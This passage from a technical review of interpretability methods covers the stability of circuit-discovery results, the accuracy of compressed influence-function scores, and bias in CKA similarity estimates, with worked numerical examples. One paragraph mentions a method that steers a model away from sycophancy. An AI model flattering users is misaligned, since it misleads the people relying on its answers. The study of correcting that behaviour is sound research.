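| Model | Task | Resampled | New data set | Reworded |
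|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Small | Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
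| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. On the five model–task combinations with both figures, the averages are 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for rewording, a wider gap than in the bottom row. Méloux and colleagues interpret this to mean that the general mechanism withstands rewording better than individual edges withstand sampling noise. But a reworded data set is also a finite sample, so it should bring about as much noise as a bootstrap sample of the same size.

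The data sets used in the tests probably also differed in size or content, judging by the accuracy of the circuits. On the name task, the Llama 3.2 1B circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from new data sets and 16% for circuits from reworded prompts. Redrawing the same prompts shouldn't make circuits that much worse. The 0.56 and the 0.80 are each informative, but the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of rewording.

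The fall in stability from GPT-2 to the larger models also doesn't establish that stability falls with size, although it may well do so, since a larger model has more edges close to the cut-off. GPT-2's perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. On the name task, the index under resampling drops from 0.67 for GPT-2 to 0.39 and 0.34 for the larger models, but with reworded prompts Llama 3.2 1B does as well as GPT-2. The Llama circuits from resampled prompts also mostly failed to reproduce the model's answers on the name and agreement tasks, and there is little reason to expect edges that don't explain the behaviour to stay the same.

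Changing the method's settings could matter more than changing the data. On the year task in the instruction-tuned model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086. One version took the median score over prompts and the other took the sum, and they also replaced activations differently. Circuit size explains part of the low overlap, since one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, which limits the index to 0.36. The circuits shared only three edges, yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts.

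Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once for GPT-2's year task and found 330 circuits, which used 464 different edges in total. About 44 of those edges formed a common core, each appearing in at least half of the circuits, while the rest appeared less often.

### A better score

Some of this instability comes from the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a correction called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. If the input moves in K steps, g_k is the gradient at the start of step k and a_k is the edge's activation there, the two scores are

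EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP = g_0 · (a_1 − a_0) + g_1 · (a_2 − a_1) + … + g_(K−1) · (a_K − a_(K−1))

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight. CEAP weights each one by how far the activation actually moved during that step.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two edges. Suppose both feed the output separately and K is 2. The first edge's activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.0, and the output rises with a slope of 1 up to 0.9 and a slope of 0.1 after that, so the edge's true effect is 0.91. The second edge's activation rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant slope of 0.7, so its effect is 0.70. EAP-IG scores the first edge at 1.0 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and ranks it below the second. CEAP scores it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, which matches its true effect and ranks it above the second.

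Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, this kind of reversal can happen with EAP-IG's score but not with the continuous version of their own. Real models mix their branches in more complicated ways, so avoiding reversals in this simple case is a minimum requirement for a score and doesn't guarantee correct rankings in practice.

The experiments used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 for each task, and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar faithfulness. Both methods used 200 steps per prompt, so CEAP needs no more compute than EAP-IG, but both are far slower than plain EAP.

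### Different sentences, different circuits

Circuits found with CEAP still differed between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

This isn't very surprising for subject-verb agreement, because the verb has to agree with the first noun after "The book from the shops" but with the second after "The books that the shop". The name task is more uniform, but the authors found that its circuit also depends on the template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports the same dependence across 15 wordings of the name task. It used a tracing method without patching, so EAP's gradient errors can't explain that result.

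These findings are compatible with the index of 0.80 for reworded prompts. Méloux and colleagues didn't reword the agreement prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole data sets. An average over many templates can stay similar across data sets even if no single template uses the averaged circuit.

The strongest evidence at a larger scale comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). They wrote variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the other variants. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness fell by more than bootstrapping the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7.

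In one task, the model reads a list of which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for the first item on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 (1 matches the full model) on prompts about that item, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

Pooling prompts from different tasks can hide differences in how the model handles them. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of box prompts and addition problems. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the model handles the two differently. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms, and its components will depend on the mix of prompts.

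### Different circuits, same computation

The opposite also happens. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) a copying task in which the prompt is "A B C D … A B C" and the correct next token is "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits.

Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly for the same kind of token. Edges that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have missed advantages of about one to three percentage points, and they didn't cover individual features within a component. They did detect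 a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect by patching. ACDC uses no gradients, so gradient error can't explain the variation between their circuits. When either of two edges can perform the same function, ACDC has to drop one, and a trivial change in the prompts can determine which.

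*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network in which two circuits with no components in common both match the full network on every input, so the difference between them doesn't come from sampling. The network takes two bits, x and y, and combines six components by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The full network outputs y. The first circuit is a single component that computes y. The second has two components, which compute x and "x exclusive-or y" and together also give y. No part of either circuit can be removed without breaking the match, and their Jaccard index is 0.

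A researcher can therefore get an unstable circuit for at least four reasons:

- The gradient estimate is noisy or biased. Exact patching of the disputed edges reveals this, and a score such as CEAP reduces it.
- The sample is too small. More prompts of the same kind help.
- The prompts trigger different mechanisms. More prompts only fix the proportions of the mixture, and the researcher has to split them by template or variant.
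- Several circuits do the same job. No amount of data or precision will single one out, although each of them may support the same claim about how the model works.

Only the first two are approximation errors. The exact scores on GPT-2 and the ACDC results show that the other two would remain even with unlimited computation.

A researcher doesn't always need a circuit's exact edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and uses them to make vectors that steer the model away from sycophancy. Circuits built from two samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and changed the model's behaviour by almost the same amount. The method averages over the features in a circuit, which smooths out the differences between edges.

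### When a faithfulness score explodes

Circuits can also look worse than they are because of the way researchers measure faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's change in task score between the two prompts) / (full model's change)

If the full model's score changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, faithfulness is 0.9. If they change by 0.005 and 0.055, the gap is still 0.05 but faithfulness is 11.

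Wu and colleagues found that this division by a tiny number accounts for the most extreme scores. For one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and rose to around 80 when they added more edges. Scores tended to be worst on prompts where the full model's output changed least, even though the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. So a wide spread of faithfulness scores across prompts isn't good evidence that a circuit is unreliable. The division problem doesn't affect the bootstrap results above, which compare edges and final answers.

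### Circuits with guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt with a fixed probability p, runs any circuit-discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit if it wins more than a share τ of the votes, stays out if it loses by the same margin, and otherwise counts as undecided. With 99.9% confidence, no decided edge would change sides if someone added, removed or replaced up to r prompts, where

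r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

The name-task experiment in GPT-2 Small used 100 prompts, p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 9. The certified circuit kept 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both circuits answered every test prompt correctly.

The method takes little extra compute because a prompt's scores don't depend on the other prompts, so a researcher can compute them once and re-average them for each vote. On an image model, 1,000 votes took 2.4 times as long as a single run, instead of 1,000 times as long. Reusing scores also lets a researcher run an ordinary bootstrap with almost no extra compute for any method that averages scores over prompts.

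The largest certificates are harder to interpret. With p = 0.99, the formula allows up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but each vote is then based on one prompt on average, and about 37% of the random subsets contain none. The guarantee also covers only stability, so a mistake that the underlying method makes on every subset would be certified too. GPT-2 Small is the largest language model that Anani and colleagues tested.

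Hadad and colleagues test whether a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a small region around the examples. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a verifier, a program that proves mathematical bounds on a network's output. Circuits found by checking only the sampled inputs looked just as good, but they stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the data set.

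On image networks with 8 to 72 components, each verified circuit took 3 to 90 minutes to compute, compared with less than a second for the usual methods. GPT-2 Small has hundreds of times as many edges, and the general verification problem is NP-hard, so there is no prospect yet of proving such a property for a large language model.

### Is 0.8 the right threshold?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

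Reporting the figure is a good idea, but one threshold can't suit every circuit because the index depends on circuit size. In their own bootstrap test, only one of the eight model–task combinations passes, and that is the GPT-2 circuit with a single edge. Two random circuits that each keep 90% of a model's edges would have an expected index of 0.82. Researchers also choose very different circuit sizes. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues report a circuit with 20 edges, while the certified circuit has about 4,200.

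The index also falls when two circuits differ only in how many edges they include. If one circuit contains all of another and is twice as large, they score 0.5 even if their edges are ranked identically. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, reports a typical index of 0.53 between random seeds on the name task. That is below the threshold, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were in the larger one, and the index was 205 times the value expected by chance.

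Overlap also doesn't track function closely. Among the task variants that Rai and colleagues compared, circuits that worked in both directions had a median index of 0.54, and circuits that worked in only one direction had 0.55. A direct test of function is to run each resampled circuit on the prompts that produced the others, and on templates that weren't used to find any of them. Makou and colleagues add that the test should keep only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, as many studies do, raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

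A high index doesn't rule out a consistent error either, since a gradient method that underestimates a head's effect on every prompt could leave that head out of all 100 bootstrap circuits. To support a claim about one edge, the researcher can report how often it appears across the resamples and then measure its effect with exact patching.

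## Does compressing gradients change which training examples look influential?

Circuits describe how a finished model produces an answer, while influence functions estimate which training texts led it to that answer. Influence functions use a formula instead of retraining the model, and for a large model that formula requires three approximations: a simplified curvature matrix, compressed gradients and a sample of the training text.

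### From retraining to a formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each text. At the lowest average loss over n training examples, the examples' gradients cancel out. Deleting an example with gradient g leaves an imbalance of −g/n, and the parameters have to move until the gradients cancel again. If H is the Hessian of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, the required movement is H⁻¹g/n. The loss on a query text with gradient g′ then changes by about

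g′ᵀH⁻¹g / n

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training it on 1, 2, 3 and 6 sets θ to their average, 3. Deleting the 6 moves θ to 2, while the influence-function formula predicts 2.25. For a query of 2, the formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.75, but it actually falls by 0.5. The formula gets the sign right but not the size because it treats the deletion as a tiny change, which it usually is when the deleted example is one of a million.

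In a neural network, H can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so researchers replace it with a matrix F that is never negative. They also drop the constant 1/n, which leaves

influence = gᵀF⁻¹g′

A positive score means that deleting the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example helped.

### Simplifying the curvature

A common choice of F is the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the training examples. For Llama 3 405B it would have about 1.6 × 10²³ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between different weight matrices and approximates each weight matrix's share of F with two smaller matrices, one for the inputs to that weight matrix and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a Llama weight matrix with 16,384 inputs and 53,248 outputs, this reduces 7.6 × 10¹⁷ entries to 3.1 billion.

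K-FAC's split assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. A example with a single weight and two training tokens shows the effect when they don't. The input and output gradient are both 2 for the first token and both 0 for the second. The weight's gradient is their product, so it is 4 for the first token and 0 for the second, and its mean square is 8. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input (2) by the mean squared output gradient (2) and gets 4. Since influence is divided by curvature, halving the curvature doubles every score.

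EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, makes another pass over the data to measure the gradient's actual mean square along each of K-FAC's directions. That fixes the one-weight example, but with many weights the directions can be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't change them. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that errors of this kind remain however much data a researcher uses to fit the tables. Their alternative samples many slightly altered copies of the parameters and measures how the losses on two texts vary together. It needs no curvature matrix, but it introduces sampling error instead.

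In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each simplification of the Hessian reduces the accuracy of influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained them on random halves of the data, about 5,000 times per setting. They compared the methods by linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the actual retraining results and those the influence scores predict. The Hessian scored about the same as its non-negative substitute or slightly higher. The version that ignores interactions between layers came next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC.

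The approximation step that added the most numerical error didn't always lower LDS the most. In eight-layer networks, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 41–60% of the total curvature error, depending on how long the networks had trained. But early in training, replacing the Hessian with its non-negative substitute caused only 3.5% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) refines EK-FAC's estimate with a few hundred further steps that use a less simplified form of the curvature. This improved LDS in almost all of the paper's tests. With averaging over several trained models, LDS for a convolutional image network rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

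### Why preserving distances isn't enough

Even with K-FAC, one example's gradient takes up 810 gigabytes for Llama 3 405B. A common random projection reduces the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 × 64 numbers, or about 7 megabytes in total for seven matrices in each of 126 layers. Researchers often justify this step with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection roughly preserves distances. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that the lemma isn't enough to justify it, because computing influence requires inverting a matrix, and projection changes that matrix.

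The problem appears even with two training examples, such as a pair with gradients (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). Their empirical Fisher matrix has a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The first example's influence on itself is 4/4 + 0.01/0.01 = 2, and its influence on the second example is 4/4 − 0.01/0.01 = 0.

Adding the entries of each gradient compresses it to one number. This is one possible outcome of a random projection with entries of +1 and −1. The gradients become 2.1 and 1.9, and the curvature becomes 4.01. Both lengths change by only about 5%, and the distance between the gradients doesn't change. But the influences become 2.1 × 2.1/4.01 = 1.10 and 2.1 × 1.9/4.01 = 0.995, so the second example, which had no influence on the first before compression, now looks almost as influential as the first example itself.

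Hu and colleagues proved that this formula stays exact after projection only if the compressed vectors have at least as many dimensions as the rank of F, the number of independent directions among the training gradients. If they have fewer, the projection sends some combination of training gradients to zero, and the compressed score for that combination is zero whatever its true influence. A projection with normally distributed entries gives the exact scores once it meets this minimum. For a million documents with independent gradients, the rank is a million, so the projection needs at least a million dimensions, whereas the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula, log(n)/ε², would give about 1,400 for a 10% error.

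### What regularisation changes

In practice, researchers usually add a small constant λ to every curvature, which gives

influence = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g′

This regularisation limits the weight of directions with little curvature. In the two-example case with λ = 0.1, the projection is now fairly accurate, with exact scores of 1.07 and 0.88 and compressed scores of 1.07 and 0.97.

The number of dimensions needed no longer depends on the rank but on the effective dimension,

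d_λ = sum over the eigenvalues of F of eigenvalue/(eigenvalue + λ)

where the eigenvalues are the curvatures of F along perpendicular directions. A direction with curvature far above λ counts as nearly one dimension, and a direction with curvature far below λ counts for almost nothing. For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

| λ | Contribution of each eigenvalue | d_λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 + 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.500 + 0.091 | 3.49 |
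| 1 | 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.500 + 0.091 + 0.010 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.909 + 0.500 + 0.091 + 0.010 + 0.001 | 1.51 |

Hu and colleagues proved that about d_λ/ε² dimensions are enough, and that a Gaussian projection with fewer fails for some matrices. At ε = 0.1 this is 100 times d_λ, which is smaller than the rank only if d_λ is below 1% of the rank. A million independent gradients have a rank of one million, so d_λ would have to be under 10,000.

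The guarantee also allows more error than it seems to. It says that

|compressed score − exact score| ≤ ε · √(gᵀF⁻¹g) · √(g′ᵀF⁻¹g′)

and the two square roots contain influences without regularisation, which can be far larger than the regularised scores. If 5,000 training gradients are independent, each example's unregularised influence on itself is 5,000, while the average regularised one equals d_λ. With d_λ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound permits an error of 500 on a typical score of 100.

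Actual errors were much smaller. On three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each, Hu and colleagues found that errors started to fall once the number of dimensions reached about d_λ. With 10 to 100 times d_λ dimensions, compressed scores predicted the results of retraining almost as well as they did at their best.

A researcher can make a projection look accurate by raising λ, but this also changes the score that the projection is approximating. In the two-example case, regularisation moved the exact scores from 2 and 0 to 1.07 and 0.88. Some regularisation is still useful, because without it any two training examples with independent gradients have zero influence on each other. Hu and colleagues found that the projection error was smallest for large λ, while an intermediate λ usually predicted retraining best. Wang and colleagues found on two image tasks that keeping only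 the high-curvature directions made predictions clearly worse, so the directions that a large λ suppresses contain useful information. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using a large projection to choose the λ that performs best on a validation set, then looking for the smallest projection that works at that λ.

The popular 64 × 64 projection is fast because it compresses the inputs and the output gradients separately, but each side must then be large enough on its own, so the total size grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Ignoring constants, 64 dimensions per side cover an effective dimension of 16 at ε = 0.5 and less than 1 at ε = 0.1. The theory covers K-FAC but not EK-FAC, because the eigenvalue correction breaks the structure the proof relies on.

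### Queries unlike the training data

The bounds so far assume that the query's gradient is a combination of training gradients. The gradient of a new query usually has a part that isn't. That part doesn't affect the exact score, but a random projection mixes it with the rest, causing an error that Hu and colleagues call "leakage."

Suppose that the only training gradient is (2, 0) and the query's gradient is (0, 1). They are orthogonal, so the exact influence is 0. Compressing each gradient to the sum of its entries gives 2 for the training example and 1 for the query, with a curvature of 4. With λ = 0.1 added to the curvature, the compressed score is 2/4.1 = 0.49, half the training example's score for itself. Subtracting the second entry from the first, instead of adding them, gives a score of −0.49.

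For new queries, the bound on leakage again requires a number of dimensions proportional to the rank, even with regularisation. Leakage fell quickly in the image experiments as the projection grew, but the theoretical guarantees are weakest for new queries, which are what researchers mostly ask about. Since even the sign of a document's score can change, a researcher should distrust any score that depends on the projection's random seed.

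### Compressed scores against retraining

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared projected and full EK-FAC with retraining on three language models. They continued each model's training on 512 passages of 128 tokens, then repeated the run 50 times with a different passage removed each time. For each of 64 new passages, they computed the Spearman correlation between the influence scores and the measured changes in loss, then averaged the correlations.

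| Model | Projected EK-FAC | Full EK-FAC | Time, projected | Time, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 15 s | 17 s |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 50 s | 447 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 126 s | 3,444 s |

Projection did not measurably lower the correlation on the two smaller models. It lowered the correlation by a quarter on the largest model and made the calculation 27 times faster. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means the method orders about 64% of pairs correctly, and 0.30 means about 60%. Neither correlation is high enough to identify the single most influential passage.

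The drop on the 7B model may reflect its size, but three models from three families, each trained with one seed, aren't enough to establish a trend. All 64 queries share the same 50 deletions, so they amount to far fewer than 64 independent measurements. On GPT-2, the gap of 0.04 between projected and full scores is hard to interpret because two implementations of full EK-FAC differed by 0.02. Each run had only 16 updates on about 65,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about the influence of text seen early in a pretraining run of trillions of tokens.

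The choice of method mattered more than compression. AdamW-influence follows an example's effect through each later optimiser update. With ten random sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer, it scored 0.63 on the 7B model in 170 seconds, well above full EK-FAC, and with sets of 512 it scored 0.44. The test favours this kind of method because the reference replays one training run, whereas EK-FAC assumes that training has reached a minimum.

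Two methods can correlate similarly with retraining and still pick different texts. Two rankings that correlate with a third at 0.42 and 0.43 could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.64 to nearly 1. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings directly, using 16 pairs of queries and 500,000 sentences for each of four grammatical patterns. The K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had correlations of at least 0.97. It also made little difference whether the curvature was applied before the projection or built into it (correlations of 0.90–0.97).

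A third scheme leaves the training gradients uncompressed and simplifies the query gradients instead. Its rankings correlated with the projected ones at only 0.20–0.75. None of these schemes is exact, so the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The share of relevant sentences in the third scheme's top ten was at most six percentage points below the best scheme's. Influential texts therefore tend to be relevant whichever scheme is used, but the specific texts ranked as most influential might change.

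### Do the top-ranked texts contain the right evidence?

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even LDS takes hundreds of retraining runs, so their benchmark judges attribution methods by how useful the selected texts are. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines such as text classifiers sometimes matched or outperformed influence scores.

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models more sparingly. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the other model got wrong, which is evidence that the first model learned the answers from the sentences the second never saw. Then they checked whether influence scores found those sentences. To isolate the property, they ranked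 sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical wrong one.

For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the pattern. The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Some apparent misses were reasonable, though, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may also help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

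K-FAC was the best influence method on all four patterns, and plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was the weakest overall. EK-FAC's extra correction raised the average share of relevant sentences by at most half a percentage point over K-FAC with the same projection, although Hong and colleagues found that the step between the two methods was the largest source of curvature error. Finding relevant texts seems to require less accurate curvature estimates than predicting the effect of deleting them.

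Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences naming both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and only 26% doing so for a model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one part. These results come from small models and one training seed.

### When no supporting document turns up

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus. For the grammatical patterns, cutting the sample to 500,000 changed the share of relevant sentences in the top ten by no more than four percentage points. An average like this changes little when the sample shrinks, but most of the specific sentences in the top ten are replaced, because a random tenth of the sample contains on average only one of the original ten.

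For each fact, the researchers added to the sample every sentence they had identified as supporting it. Otherwise, the sample would have missed most of the evidence. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, 5 million sentences are about 2% of a 5.6-billion-token corpus. A random sample of that size has an 80% chance of missing all ten sentences that support a fact, and it would need to cover 26% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The reported success rates therefore describe a search in which the known evidence is always present.

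A claim that no document supported an answer is much weaker when it rests on a sample. Suppose a researcher samples 5 million documents at random from a corpus of 10 billion and finds none that supports the answer. Even if the method detects every supporting document, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the corpus contains fewer than about 6,000 of them. If the method detects 30%, the limit rises to about 20,000. Missed evidence is a realistic concern. Ruis and colleagues found in 2025, using EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, that documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

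Scoring the whole corpus wouldn't fully solve this. If a thousand documents state the same fact, deleting any one barely changes the model's answer, so each can have an exact influence near zero even though the answer depends on the group. To look for missing evidence, a researcher can run a keyword search over the full corpus, which needs no gradients, and then compute influence scores for the documents it finds.

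Even a complete search that found nothing wouldn't prove that the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it. Sindlinger and colleagues took all the well-supported facts that their Wikipedia model had learned and removed every sentence they could find that linked the two parts of any of these facts. The retrained model still got about 60% of those facts right. It may have inferred them from other texts, or the filters may have missed some wordings.

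## Do similarity and dimension measurements survive subsampling?

Researchers also compare whole layers or models by measuring how similarly two networks represent the same inputs or how many dimensions a layer uses. Unlike matching SAE features between runs, these measurements need no dictionary, only activations for a sample of inputs. But the standard formulas give results that vary with sample size, and the resulting error can be larger than the difference a researcher wants to measure.

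### Comparing two layers

Two layers may have different widths, and their coordinates have no shared meaning, so a researcher can't compare their activations directly. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which inputs each layer treats as similar:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record one activation per input from each layer.
2. Subtract each layer's average activation.
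3. For each layer, compute the dot product of every pair of activations. This gives two n × n tables, K and L.
4. Compute

CKA = sum of K_ij · L_ij / √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that CKA gave consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random starts, while several older measures didn't.

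### Why unrelated layers look alike

The problem comes from pairing inputs with themselves. Every activation has a large dot product with itself, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal even if the layers have nothing in common. With only two inputs, CKA is always 1, because subtracting the average turns each layer's two activations into opposites and gives both tables the same pattern.

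For larger samples, suppose that two unrelated layers of width d produce independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the averages makes little difference here, so we can ignore it. The n diagonal products add about nd² to the numerator, and the other products average zero. In the denominator, the diagonal contributes n(d² + 2d), and each of the n(n − 1) other entries has an average square of d, which makes nd(n + d + 1) in total. So

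CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d + 1)] = d/(n + d + 1)

The right answer is 0. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a general formula that reduces to this one when the widths are equal.

Layers that do share something also look too similar. If the true CKA is c and the layers share a random signal of the same kind, a similar calculation gives an estimate of about

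[d + (n + 1) · c] / (n + d + 1)

which is a weighted average of 1 and the true value.

| Width | Inputs | Estimate if true CKA is 0 | Estimate if true CKA is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 16,384 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 16,384 | 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

A researcher who tests models of different sizes on the same 1,000 inputs could therefore conclude that larger models are more alike, even if their true similarity doesn't change with size. At a width of 16,384, it takes 1.6 million inputs to bring the chance value below 0.01.

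Published simulations agree with the formula. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, simulated unrelated layers and found that CKA approached 0.8 as the width grew relative to the number of inputs. The formula gives 0.8 when the width is four times the number of inputs. Murphy and colleagues compared a random layer of width 1,024 with others of width 10 to 250,000, using 1,024 inputs. Their formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71, and the simulated score also rose with width.

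### Removing the self-comparisons

The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. In 2012 Song and colleagues derived an estimate of CKA's numerator, known as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), that is right on average for any sample size:

HSIC = [ sum of K_ij·L_ij − 2/(n − 2) · sum of k_i·l_i + k·l/((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / [n(n − 3)]

Here K and L are the tables before centring, with zeros on the diagonal. The totals of row i in K and L are k_i and l_i, and the grand totals are k and l. The last two terms centre the tables without reintroducing the diagonal entries. Corrected CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), and it can be slightly negative.

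The correction works well on real networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) shuffled the inputs of one layer so that the pairs no longer matched. With 25,000 inputs and widths of 1,024 and 2,048, corrected CKA was at most 0.00054. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to language-model representations or shuffling them raised standard CKA but not corrected CKA.

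Murphy and colleagues also compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same images. For magnetic recordings (MEG), standard CKA was as high with shuffled images as with correctly matched ones, and corrected CKA was about zero. For fMRI, corrected CKA showed a small real similarity. A researcher who used only standard CKA, without a shuffled control, would have reported that the networks resembled both kinds of recording.

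### Averaging over mini-batches

A table of similarities between every pair of a million inputs has a trillion entries. For linear CKA, a researcher can use tables of coordinate products instead, as for PCA, but the tables for all pairs of layers in Llama 3 405B would take up 8.6 terabytes. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) avoids storing such large tables by computing corrected HSIC on batches of 256 inputs and averaging each of the three HSIC terms over the batches before dividing. The tables for all 126 Llama layers would then take up about 33 megabytes per batch.

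They proved that the result converges to the value for the full data. They used batches of 256, so each input was compared with only 255 others at a time, and they went through the test images ten times with new random batches. *Objectives Matter* (2023) tested image models with batches of 32 to 1,024 inputs and totals of 1,000 to a million inputs, and found no noticeable differences.

Averaging over batches wouldn't fix the standard formula, though. Unrelated layers of width 16,384 could score 0.98 on every batch of 256, and the average would still be 0.98 however many batches were used.

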